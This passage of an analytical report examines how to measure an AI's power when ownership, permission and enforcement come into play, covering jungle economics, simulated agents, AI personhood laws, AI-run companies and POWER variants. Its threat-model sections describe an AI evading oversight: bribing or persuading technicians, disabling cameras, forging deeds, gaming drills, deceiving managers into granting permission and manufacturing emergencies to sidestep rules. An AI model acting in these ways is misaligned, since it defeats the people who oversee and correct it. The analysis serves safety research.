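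Piccione and Rubinstein describe their model as rudimentary. It takes each agent's strength as given, using strength consumes no resources, and weaker agents can't combine against a stronger one. It also limits how much each agent can consume, because otherwise the strongest would take everything and the other firms in the example would end up with nothing. This limit is reasonable for people, who can eat only so much, but less so for an AI, which could run as many warehouses as it had credentials for.

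Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model has no concept of ownership. An agent's share is whatever stronger agents have chosen to leave. Adding production causes difficulties, because goods must be produced before anyone can take them, and the basic model starts with all the goods already there. In the closing comments, Piccione remarks that it isn't clear how firms would operate in the jungle, since "ownership is not defined".

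### When an enforced market does better

*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) compares the jungle with a market in which the state enforces property and contracts. People first choose an occupation, which determines what they can produce and consume. In the market, they then trade at common prices. In the jungle, a random draw ranks them by strength, and the strongest choose first. The jungle has no enforceable payments, so nobody can compensate a stronger person for taking less.

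With everyone's occupation held fixed, the market produces at least as much total value as the jungle. The three firms show why, although Carbajal and colleagues use goods that can be divided. Suppose the assets have these values, in thousands of dollars:

| Firm | Warehouse | Lorry | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Birch | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Cedar | 8 | 1 | 12 |

With Ash strongest and Cedar weakest, the jungle allocation is worth 10 + 6 + 1 = 17. The market allocation is worth 9 + 20 + 12 = 41, the highest possible total. Ash would lose only 1 by moving from the warehouse to the lorry, and Birch would gain 14 by moving into the warehouse. Birch would be willing to pay Ash to move, but such a payment is impossible in the jungle. If all six orders of strength are equally likely, the jungle's average total is about 31.7.

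The two totals are equal if there are enough resources for everyone to have their favourite bundle at once. The market's total is strictly higher if the goods could fully satisfy some individual, but doing so would lower the total. Ash is such an individual in the example, since any allocation that gives it the warehouse is worth at most 25.

When people can choose different occupations in the two systems, the comparison needs two further conditions. Every occupation open to people in the jungle must also be open to them in the market, and the market must be perfectly competitive, meaning that nobody can change prices by switching occupation. If both conditions hold, any market equilibrium has at least as high a total value as any jungle equilibrium.

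Carbajal and colleagues suggest that a group might do better in a "jungle" economy, where power determines who holds what, than in a market if law, stigma or force keeps it out of some occupations in the market, or if a few firms can rig prices. They also cite research from eastern Congo in which some forms of rule by armed groups improved household welfare. An AI that can't legally own land or sign contracts is similarly excluded from the market, though the model is about people's welfare and doesn't consider AI systems.

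The main result also concerns totals, so it doesn't imply that everybody prefers the market. Ash gets 9 in the market but 10 in the jungle when it is the strongest, which gives it a reason to resist enforcement. Carbajal and colleagues prove a result about individuals only when everyone is identical and makes the same choices in the jungle. In that case, each person expects to do at least as well in the market, even without perfect competition.

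### Simulated worlds

In economic models, researchers write down the rule for taking things and work out its consequences. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they instead build a small simulated world where programs learn by trial and error how to act. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023 and used agents trained from scratch. Agents built on language models have learned from human writing, much of it about property, so the older results are mainly useful for showing what can arise without any concept of ownership.

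In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) put four agents on a grid with fruit in two corners and green vegetables in the other two. An agent earns a reward of 0.1 for each step on which it eats one kind of food and 1 for each step on which it eats both. During the day it has time to empty one patch of food. At night it can lose up to 10 points per step in the dark, so the agents learn to gather at a campfire in the middle. They can pick up all the food of one kind on a square or put down half a unit at a time, but they have no action for trading, fighting or stealing.

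For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents gathered food by day and sat by the fire at night, eating only what they had collected. At around 55,000 rounds they began to exchange food. Two agents on neighbouring squares would each put down half a unit, change places and pick up what the other had left. The total exchanged over three nights rose from half a unit at first to about nine units each of fruit and greens. By then the agents had formed two pairs, each exchanging about 1.5 units of each food a night, compared with an ideal of 2.5.

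Exchange didn't arise when Garbus and Pollack removed enough of the pressure to gather for long periods. The agents also learned to avoid being cheated by their partners, though a third agent could sometimes take the food. Garbus and Pollack compare some of what they saw to tolerated theft, a term from biology for letting others take food because it isn't worth defending.

Agents in this world have no legal title to food, but the program prevents them from taking food that another agent is carrying. Food on the ground goes to whichever agent picks it up first. Agents trade by briefly putting food on the ground, where it is unprotected, in half-unit amounts that limit the loss if something goes wrong. A measure of an agent's power in this world would have to count food on the ground in a neighbouring square as available to that agent, regardless of who put it there.

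In the earlier Fruit Market experiment by Johanson and colleagues (2022), agents offered apples for bananas, and the program carried out each trade as soon as another agent accepted. As Garbus and Pollack recount, the agents learned to haggle, and on some maps they became merchants who bought apples where they were plentiful and sold them where they were scarce. When agents could instead drop and pick up fruit, they learned not to give any away, and exchange required the built-in trading system. That system amounts to a court that enforces every contract instantly and without error, and the only thing resembling legal title is a count of what each agent holds.

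Researchers have also studied punishment among learning agents. In a simulated world called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears pollution from a river, and agents can fire a beam that fines another agent. Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) gave each agent a classifier, a program that learned from public punishments what the group disapproved of. With additions like this, agents learned to punish those who ate apples without cleaning. In a foraging world built by Köster and colleagues (2022), agents punished one another for eating a poisonous berry. The agents did better overall when a second rule banned a harmless berry, because this rule gave them more practice at enforcement.

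Neither world includes ownership, since an apple or berry goes to whichever agent eats it. Both include something like the enforceable duties that Cole and Grossman consider essential to a right, but these are duties to clean the river or avoid a berry, and they don't protect any agent's property. The experiments therefore suggest that agents can learn to enforce rules without a state, but they don't test whether agents would learn to protect one another's possessions.

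More recently, *Law in Silico* (2025) used language models to simulate a society with lawmaking, courts and enforcement, including a case with one company and three workers. A transparent legal system that worked well and adapted to new problems protected vulnerable individuals better than a poorly functioning one. The simulation has written laws as well as patterns of punishment, so an agent can have a legal claim that nobody honours, like a company that holds the deed to a warehouse it can't enter. The foraging worlds have no equivalent of such a claim.

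## AI agents with access to assets they do not own

AI agents that work with real accounts and machines can use many assets, but the law doesn't recognise them as owners of any. A company that holds the deed to a warehouse it can't enter is in the reverse position, because it has a legal claim without control.

### Whether an AI system can hold title

Only legal persons can own property, meaning human beings and entities that the law treats as persons, such as companies. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein describe today's AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, and call contracts between humans and advanced AIs "unenforceable at best" under present law. No jurisdiction appears to let an AI system hold title in its own name.

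Some US states have passed or proposed laws to deny AI legal personhood or ownership of property. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and the bill as introduced lists AI alongside land, weather and plants. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, says the law was enacted on 1 May 2024. According to Fox News, a 2022 Idaho measure reserves personhood for human beings, and a Missouri bill would stop AI systems from owning property.

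An Ohio bill would explicitly prevent AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Ohio House of Representatives still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026. In September 2026, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and can't be used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

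These rules against AI ownership do not change what an AI system can access. If Ohio passed its bill, an AI running a warehouse in Columbus could still open all the same doors. Under them, a measure that counted only what an AI owns would give every AI system a score of zero, whether it managed a thousand bank accounts or had no access to anything.

An AI might also run a company that owns assets. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that Delaware requires company directors to be human, but that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm". Even in those states, the organisation, not the software, legally owns the assets. A measure could credit them to the AI only after establishing that the AI controls the organisation.

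### Access with and without permission

An AI agent can have access to many assets without owning any. Suppose a user connects a savings account to a shopping agent so that it can buy things online for them. The user owns the money and the purchases, so a measure based on legal ownership gives the agent a score of zero, while a measure based on control counts everything the agent could buy.

Suppose a different agent breaks into a government health portal that neither it nor its developer has any right to use. A measure based on legal ownership again gives the agent a score of zero, while a measure based on control counts whatever the agent could read or change while it had access.

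The control-based measure treats the two cases alike, although the shopping agent has its user's permission and the other agent has none. A penalty that excluded assets belonging to the AI's principal would distinguish them, because the portal belongs to a third party. But it would also exclude the shopping agent's access to its user's savings, even if the user could not stop a payment.

### What the state of a language-model agent contains

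A language model reads and writes text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a website or making a payment, using functions that developers call tools. To calculate the power of an agent built this way, a modeller has to include in the state the tools it can call, the credentials it holds, the money it can still spend, and the condition of the websites and accounts it works on.

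The state also has to include the agent's memory. Many agents keep only part of what they have seen, so an agent may read a password on one page and lose it before reaching the login form. A note saved to a file can be as useful to such an agent as a new tool.

Spending limits affect power in the same way as other restrictions on use. Suppose a user connects a bank card to a shopping agent. The user owns the money throughout, but the agent can put it to any one of nine lasting uses, including leaving it in the account. If each use has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 0.9. If a $100 limit rules out six of the uses, POWER falls to 0.75. If the user disconnects the card, the agent can only leave the money where it is, and POWER is 0.5.

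*SafeMCP* uses a simpler definition, in which an agent's power in a state s is the set of actions available to it there:

Φ(s) = the actions in A that the agent can take in state s

A is the full list of actions in the model. For these agents, most actions are calls to tools. In the paper's example, an agent gains access to an administrator account, and the set of actions it can take grows to include a call to a tool that disables the firewall.

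The definition produces a set of tools rather than a score. One state clearly gives more power than another if it offers all the same tools and some extra ones, which resembles the simplest of Tarsney's tests. If each state offers a tool that the other lacks, the definition alone doesn't rank them. Counting the tools would rank them, but crudely. Five tools that read the same file would count as five, and a payment tool would count as one whether its limit was $100 or $100,000.

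The set depends on credentials and permissions but not on ownership. A tool that pays suppliers from the company's account is in the set if the agent can call it. If the company revokes the agent's access, the tool is no longer in the set. The company owns the money in both cases.

### Estimating empowerment from what an agent does

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry into later states, from records of what the agent did and what it saw next. This method does not require a modeller to write down every state and probability, which is possible for a warehouse with two doors but not for an agent on the open web.

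They change the definition in one important respect. Standard empowerment uses whichever pattern of actions would carry the most information. Song and colleagues use the agent's actual pattern and call the result effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = the average of log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

The average covers the states the agent visits, the actions it takes and the states that follow a random number of steps later. An action contributes 1 bit if knowing it doubles the predicted probability of the later state, and nothing if knowing it doesn't improve the prediction.

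Suppose an AI can either ship the parcels in a warehouse or lock everyone out permanently. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit if it does each half the time, 0.08 bits if it ships the parcels 99 times in 100, and 0 if it always ships them. Standard empowerment is 1 bit in all three cases. A bank login that an AI holds but never uses therefore adds nothing to its effective empowerment. This makes effective empowerment a poor guide to what an AI could do if it began to behave differently, which the other measures are meant to capture.

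The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to count how often each action led to each later state. This works badly with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are counted as two different states. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, first converts text into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It is then trained to distinguish the observation that actually came later from observations taken from other runs. It does this once with the agent's action as an input and once without it, and its estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

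Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two puzzles small enough to calculate directly: a five-by-five grid with boxes in it, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. Its estimates ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, the typical error on the grid was about 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for counting.

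Greater access also raised empowerment in the grid. An agent shut in by boxes it couldn't move had very low empowerment, an agent with an open route had more, and an agent that could push the boxes had the most. Skill also matters. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment on a grid with movable boxes fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the agent could still have made the same moves.

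They then tested agents on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had the highest estimates of the four models, between about 0.46 and 0.71 bits depending on the site. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimates tended to do better at their tasks. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

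In the experiment most relevant to access, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it had a memory of its previous step. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and a smaller model with the same memory failed in all 182.

The average estimate was 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True values can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username is useless with the wrong password. EELMA had no information about which pages or actions mattered, so it identified the login only from what the agent could do afterwards. Song and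 colleagues suggest using such estimates to detect when an agent gains access to a restricted system.

The result supports the view that working credentials raise this measure, but an estimate of this kind could miss the power of a more competent agent. The agent typed a valid password 244 times and an invalid one 265 times, so seeing which one it typed made a real difference to predicting the login. An agent that typed the right password every time would get 0 bits for doing so under the definition, because an observer could have predicted the login without seeing the action. The experiment also doesn't test whether a change of legal title would affect the estimate, because it had no owner who might object and no bank that might check a name.

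In about 40% of its runs on the copy of Reddit, one Qwen model left the test site for real websites. This raised the measure's estimate for the model even though it did badly at its tasks. Song and colleagues regard the increase as artificial, which is reasonable for a measure of skill, but it is arguably correct for a measure of power because an agent that gets out of its test environment can reach more.

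The other failure is a genuine error, in which EELMA counted error messages as influence over the environment. In a simulated shop's customer service, small models made up tool calls and received many different error messages. An AI that typed random codes into a locked door could score well in the same way if each code produced a different message. Leaving error messages out of the sensor would help, but a modeller would have to recognise them first.

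### Companies that AIs would run

If AI systems increasingly use assets they can't own, one response is to create a legal owner suited to the way they work. Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and its human owners would be named on record.

The proposal is mainly meant to solve a problem of identification. An AI agent can make seventeen copies of itself for one task and delete them afterwards, leaving a court with nobody to hold responsible. An A-corp would outlast the copies. If it had to pay damages, the AIs running it would lose money and computing power they needed for their goals, so they would have a reason to prevent harm even if they didn't care about the law.

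The human owners would give an AI manager a digital key with "owner" permissions. Despite the name, the AI that holds this key doesn't own anything, but it can spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It can also issue limited permissions to other AIs. One might be able to approve purchases of up to $100, while another could inspect settings but not change them. A public registry could record these limits, and a supplier's system would reject any purchase above the limit.

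Arbel and colleagues give the example of an A-corp that owns the stock in a warehouse and a digital wallet for buying more. Suppose these are worth $1 million, and one AI holds the main key while an assistant AI can spend only $100. A measure based on title assigns the $1 million to the A-corp and nothing to either AI. If the measure treats the A-corp and its AIs as one, it credits the full $1 million to each AI, including the assistant. A control-based measure gives the AI with the main key a high score and the assistant a much lower one.

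The two measures would also respond differently if the human owners sold the A-corp. Its ownership would change, but the AI manager's power would stay the same unless the new owners replaced its key or were more likely to intervene. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that human owners might withdraw all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp, a possibility that lowers the manager's POWER in the blocking model. They add that owners pleased with the results might let the AIs use some of the assets for their own purposes, as a kind of salary. That would change what the AI was allowed to do, but a control-based measure would already have counted those uses.

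The registry would make an AI's control match its legal authority more closely wherever another party has to accept a transaction. It would have less effect inside the warehouse, where an AI without permission to sell the stock could still send a forklift to crush it, unless the forklift's software also checked the registry.

A serious objection to A-corps is that an AI with harmful goals could behave well for years, build up its A-corp's assets and turn against people once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would bring this into a system where courts can monitor and confiscate the assets. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help stop any A-corp that threatens that trade. They don't claim that A-corps would solve the whole problem.

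The reply is stronger for some assets than for others. A court can freeze a bank balance through the bank and order a data centre to stop selling computing power. It would have more trouble with machinery only the AI can operate, or with money the AI has already spent on something outside the A-corp. Confiscation lowers the AI's power only if it takes assets the AI controls, and a record of what the A-corp owns may not show which assets those are.

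### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein go further and argue that AIs should have rights of their own. They mean future systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. Under present law, a company could switch off or reprogram such a system whenever its goals differed from the company's. The system would therefore have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to attack it. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, though both would be better off at peace.

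One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. The right to make contracts matters most, because trade leaves both sides better off. Property rights are needed because an AI would gain nothing from a bargain if anybody could take the proceeds.

A game illustrates the argument that repeated trade can be worth more than an attack. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A round of trade earns each side 3, but the two can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could have gained by attacking.

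The game ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more rounds, but with these numbers that is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of γ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is 300 when γ is 0.99 and exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. Very short rounds or larger gains from each trade could preserve the result. Even without discounting, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since neither side wants to be the only one trading. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and suggest that granting the rights would also signal that humans intended to cooperate.

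Under their proposal, an AI that earned $50,000 would own the money, and a title-based measure would rise from zero to $50,000. A control-based measure would rise only if the new right let the AI do more. In the earlier example of a revocable licence, the AI had a POWER of 0.65 when the company had a 1 in 100 chance of shutting it out each day. If the AI owned the warehouse and the courts reliably stopped the company from shutting it out, POWER would be 0.8. If the company had never been likely to intervene, the right would add almost nothing to POWER.

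This depends on whether judges and companies would honour an AI's legal title. Salib and Goldstein consider the view that law has little effect because both sides will follow their underlying interests regardless. They reply that individual people tend to follow written law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract without legal authority, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete AI its own bank account unless it has to.

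The main objection is that these rights would let AIs build up the wealth they need to overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein agree that the rights would give AIs more power, but argue that the danger depends on whether an AI would gain more from attacking than from continuing to trade, not only on whether it could win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. The law could also make an AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become better at harming people.

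Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails for an AI so powerful that it could win a conflict with humans while losing almost nothing, and that had no use for human work. The argument also relies on predicting what an AI would choose, whereas POWER and standard empowerment are designed to leave out the AI's choices. A designer who penalised every increase in POWER would therefore discourage an AI from acquiring the property that Salib and Goldstein think would give it a reason to keep the peace.

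## Adding ownership and enforcement to a measure of the AI's power

A designer can bring ownership into a power measure by including how people respond to the register, counting only what the AI has permission to do, or discounting assets that belong to the principal. These designs can give very different scores to the same AI in the same warehouse.

### Modelling how people enforce title

One design keeps the formula for POWER but applies it to a fuller model of the world. The state includes the register entry, and the transition function includes what owners, technicians, courts and banks do in response to it. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) similarly models groups of software agents with a normative state, which determines the rules in force, alongside the ordinary state of the environment. In one of its examples, only rules that change with circumstances can guarantee that no agent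 goes hungry forever. Property law also needs changing rules, because a sale changes who has the right to make others leave.

In the simplest case the calculation is the one for the blocking model, where POWER is 0.8 − 0.3q, and the hard part is estimating q for each possible owner. (A modeller would need similar estimates to measure the owner's own power, and the metric in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes social norms into account for that purpose.)

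Enforcement usually takes several steps. The company has to notice the misuse, decide to act and reach somebody who can stop it, and that person has to succeed. If each of these four steps happens 9 times in 10, independently of the others, q is only about 0.66.

The company could estimate q by holding drills in which a technician tries to lock the AI out. Even if all 20 of 20 drills succeed, the company could conclude only that q is at least 0.86, at the usual 95% confidence level. A more basic weakness is that drills measure how well enforcement works against an AI that isn't resisting, and an AI that recognised a drill might let it succeed.

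### When the AI can influence the enforcers

Turner and colleagues define POWER with a maximum over all policies. If the AI could bribe a guard, send the technician a forged instruction or switch off the cameras, the maximum has to include policies that do so. A modeller who treats q as a fixed number leaves those policies out and overestimates how well legal title protects the company.

Take the earlier case in which somebody stops the AI 7 times in 10 if the deed is in the company's name and 1 time in 10 if it is in the AI's. POWER is 0.59 under the company's name and 0.77 under the AI's, so the company's title lowers it by 0.18. Now suppose the AI can first send the technician a message that works half the time. If it works, the technician does nothing, and if it fails, nothing changes. The blocking probabilities fall to 0.35 and 0.05. POWER rises to about 0.71 and 0.79, and the company's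 title lowers it by only 0.08. (Both figures are slightly higher than 0.8 − 0.3q would give, because the AI wouldn't send the message for the few goals that favour eviction.)

Tampering may also be risky. Suppose a failed attempt alerts the company, which then evicts the AI for certain. For a goal that favours one of the four uses, tampering is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than 1 − q, the chance of getting away with the use without tampering. This threshold is 30% when q is 0.7, but only 5% when q is 0.95, because the AI then has little to lose. Strong enforcement therefore makes the enforcers a more attractive target.

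The four-step process is especially fragile because the AI needs to defeat only one step. If it can switch off the cameras and the company never notices the misuse, q falls from 0.66 to 0. If the company also hires an equally reliable security firm with its own cameras and keys, there are two independent routes to enforcement and q rises to about 0.88. If the AI then disables either route, q is still 0.66. But if the firm relies on the company's cameras, switching them off still reduces q to 0.

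The AI might also change the ownership records that the enforcers rely on. If it could forge a transfer of the deed, the courts might treat its shell company as the owner and send bailiffs to remove the logistics company's staff. The AI would then gain power because the courts had accurately enforced a false entry.

Persuasion is particularly hard to model. If some sequence of words would persuade the technician, the optimal policy uses it, even if no real AI could find it. As with the winning lottery ticket, the variant of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about would give a lower figure. A modeller who includes only the tricks they can think of can underestimate the AI's power, since a capable AI may think of others.

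### Counting only permitted policies

Another design leaves enforcement aside and asks how well the AI could do without breaking any rule. It keeps the formula for POWER but replaces the optimal value with the best value that a permitted policy can achieve:

permitted POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V_permitted(s) − R(s)]

With four possible uses and no enforcement, ordinary POWER is 4/5. Permitted POWER is 1/2 if the company permits only parcels, and 2/3 if it also permits furniture.

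*Big, but not unruly* (2014) makes a similar distinction in logic. Its formal language has one operator for what a group of agents has a strategy to bring about, and another for what the group can bring about if all its members comply with a given set of norms. Permitted POWER is a numerical measure of the second kind of ability.

The modeller has to specify which policies break a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that learn by trial and error. Each state carries labels, such as one for speeding, and a supervising program uses them to decide whether the agent has broken a rule. The program also takes into account arguments from several parties about whether an exception applies. For the warehouse, a label might record that servers are in the building when the company's instructions allow only parcels.

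The lower figure describes the AI's authority and doesn't measure what happens if the AI breaks the rules. An AI permitted only to store parcels scores 1/2 whether it can open a single loading bay or holds the credentials for the whole building. A safety researcher would therefore learn little from permitted POWER alone, because most dangerous policies are ones nobody permitted.

### Reporting both figures

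A designer could report ordinary and permitted POWER together. The gap between them represents control without authority.

| Uses the AI can bring about | Uses it has permission for | POWER | Permitted POWER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | All four | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All four | Parcels and furniture | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All four | Parcels | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Parcels | Parcels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
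| Parcels | All four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same scores, although the AI in the bottom row has permission for three uses it can't carry out. Permitted POWER covers only policies that the AI can follow, so it can't be higher than ordinary POWER, and the gap between the two doesn't measure authority without control. A modeller would have to measure that by repeating the calculation for an imaginary warehouse where every permitted use is also possible.

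Enforcement reduces the gap. Suppose the company permits only parcels and stops any other use with probability q, and every test goal gives eviction a reward of 0. Permitted POWER is still 1/2, and the gap is:

gap = 0.3 × (1 − q)²

The square appears because enforcement both makes an unauthorised use less likely to succeed and reduces the number of goals for which the attempt is worth making. With q at 0.7, the gap falls from 0.3 to about 0.03. If the AI can dissuade the technician half the time, q is 0.35 and the gap is 0.13. A report that still used 0.7 would make the AI look almost fully under control.

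The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Suppose one AI can put a building to four uses and has permission for one, while another can put a building to 100 uses and has permission for nine. The gap in POWER is 0.3 for the first AI and only 0.09 for the second, because extra options add little to POWER when there are already many. The gap in empowerment, if the sensor distinguishes every use, is 2 bits for the first and about 3.5 bits for the second. Neither measure of the gap reflects how harmful the forbidden uses are, so storing furniture without permission counts as much as storing explosives.

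Penalising the AI for each violation would replace the two figures with a single score that combines the AI's abilities with the size of the penalty. *Normative Multiagent Systems* allows for soft norms of this kind, which agents can break but are penalised for breaking. If the AI has permission for two of the four uses and loses 0.2 points for each day of an unauthorised use, POWER is about 0.72. With a penalty of 0.5 it is 0.68, and with a penalty of 1 it is 2/3, the same as permitted POWER. The AI can still bring about all four uses in every case, but the penalty changes how much it gains from them.

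### Obtaining permission

An AI might also enlarge its permitted set. If it has permission only for parcels, and the company grants half of its requests to use the building as it likes, permitted POWER is 0.65. This seems right, because being able to obtain permission honestly is a kind of authority. If the AI can mislead a manager into granting every request, a model that ignores the deception would give 0.8 and show no gap. The modeller has to treat either the deception as a violation or the resulting permission as void.

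Exceptions cause a similar problem. Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for behaviour in which an agent games the norms, and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in its reward. The tests in the thesis vary whether the agent or something outside it makes a norm inapplicable, and whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying fully. For example, if the company's instructions let the AI move any goods into the warehouse in an emergency, the AI could cause a power cut at a neighbouring cold store and then fill the warehouse with frozen food without technically disobeying.

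### Legal powers

The terms of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) can describe an AI's authority more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most familiar rights, including the right of private property, combine four basic elements that Hohfeld identified: privileges, claims, powers and immunities. A person with a privilege to do something has no duty to refrain from doing it. If a person has a claim, someone else owes them a duty. A power is the ability to change legal relations, and an immunity is protection against other people's powers. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, gives the example of the legal power to sell a car, which a person has because they own it.

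Permission to store parcels is a privilege, but permitted POWER also captures legal powers if the AI's actions include legal acts such as signing leases. Suppose the AI can't open any doors, but the law treats documents signed with its key as the company's. It can then lease the building permanently to a parcel firm, a server company, a frozen-food business or a furniture shop. If tenants and courts honour the leases, the AI can bring about any of the four uses without touching the building, and its POWER is 0.8. If the company has told it to deal only with the parcel firm, its permitted POWER is 1/2.

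Hohfeld also distinguished the legal power to do something from the privilege of doing it. A landowner who has promised not to sell to a certain person can still make a valid sale to that person, although the sale breaks the promise. Similarly, a lease that the AI signed against instructions might bind the company. The gap between the two figures can therefore include acts that are forbidden but legally effective. Such acts may be harder to reverse than physical misuse, because the courts would uphold the result.

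According to COHUBICOL, legal powers generally depend on legal capacity, which is why a minor can't enter into a marriage contract. In this example, an AI system that isn't a legal person would exercise the company's powers and have none of its own. Claims and immunities limit what other people may or can do to the holder, so they belong in the model of enforcement.

### Discounting what the principal owns

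The third design starts from the ordinary score and subtracts some or all of the power that comes from the principal's assets. Its appeal is that an AI could build its company an excellent warehouse without incurring a large penalty. The modeller needs a list of assets, the owner of each and a discount, d, between 0 and 1. An AI with no use of the warehouse has a POWER of 0.5, and full use of it adds 0.3. If the company owns the building, the score is:

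discounted POWER = 0.5 + (1 − d) × 0.3

With a full discount, registering the building in the company's name lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, although the AI can still bring about all four uses. The design therefore rewards registration as much as it rewards permanently deleting the AI's credentials. A discount of one half makes the false reduction smaller but doesn't remove it, because the score still falls from 0.8 to 0.65.

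The design also rewards transactions that have nothing to do with safety. If the AI is running a neighbour's building without permission, its score falls when the company buys that building. The score would fall even if the AI had arranged the purchase and nobody at the company knew how to get in.

Dividing the AI's power among separate assets is difficult too. Suppose the AI needs both the building and its forklifts for any of the four uses. Removing either one lowers POWER by 0.3, so subtracting 0.3 for each would leave 0.2, well below the score of an AI with no options. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each asset adds over every order in which the assets could be added. The first asset always adds nothing and the second adds 0.3, so each gets 0.15. If the company owns the building and a leasing firm owns the forklifts, fully discounting the company's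 assets gives a score of 0.65. If the company then buys the forklifts, the AI drives them exactly as before, but its score falls to 0.5.

Where owners can take back what they own, as supporters of a discount might say they usually can, the model of enforcement already includes that ability. If q is 0.7 under the company's title, POWER is 0.59, and a further discount for the same title would count its effect twice. A discount is easier to defend if the company must first prove that it can lock the AI out, but the discount then depends on the lockout, not the deed.

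### Voting power

Some older measures of power start from formal rules. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures of who controls companies, including the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to votes. A shareholder's index is the probability that, if all the shareholders joined a coalition one at a time in random order, their shares would turn it from a losing coalition into a winning one.

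Suppose three shareholders own 50%, 49% and 1% of the logistics company, and a decision needs more than half of the votes. Their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the holder of 1% has as much voting power as the holder of 49%. If the largest shareholder sells 1% of the company to the smallest, any two of the three can form a majority, so each index becomes 1/3 and the largest shareholder's voting power is halved. The AI's POWER does not change unless the new majority treats the AI differently.

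Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain an earlier measure by the scientist Lionel Penrose. It assumes that everyone votes yes or no at random. If r is the probability that a voter ends up on the victorious side, then:

voting power = 2r − 1

This is also the probability that the voter could reverse the result by switching sides. In 1958 the six members of the European Council of Ministers had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 12. France, with 4 votes, was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible ways the members could vote, so its voting power was 5/16. Belgium, with 2 votes, had a voting power of 3/16. Luxembourg, with 1 vote, had none, because the other members' votes always added up to an even number and so Luxembourg could never raise a total from 11 to 12.

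Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time by luck. An AI with no options has a POWER of 1/2 for a similar reason. Penrose's formula removes this luck, and the same adjustment to POWER gives 0 for a dead end and 0.6 for four lasting uses.

These indices describe the influence a voter has "by virtue of the rule", in Felsenthal and Machover's words. They would give the warehouse AI a score of 0 because it has no vote, even if it could ignore whatever the shareholders decided. Methods that trace ownership have the same limitation. Abeltino and colleagues describe one that follows chains of shareholdings above a threshold, such as 20% of the votes, until it reaches an owner whom nobody else controls. They note that it identifies formal authority rather than functional influence. For the warehouse, it would lead to the company's main shareholder, not to the AI.

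Voting rules can still improve a model of enforcement. Suppose two of the company's three directors must agree to evict the AI, eviction always works if they agree, and each director independently supports it with probability 0.8. Then q is about 0.90. If the AI wins over one director, the other two must both vote for eviction, and q falls to 0.64. Felsenthal and Machover also give a way to price a vote. Suppose someone would gain £1 million if a proposal passed and lose £1 million if it failed, and knew nothing about how anyone would vote. They should pay up to £312,500 for control of France's vote in 1958, and nothing for Luxembourg's.

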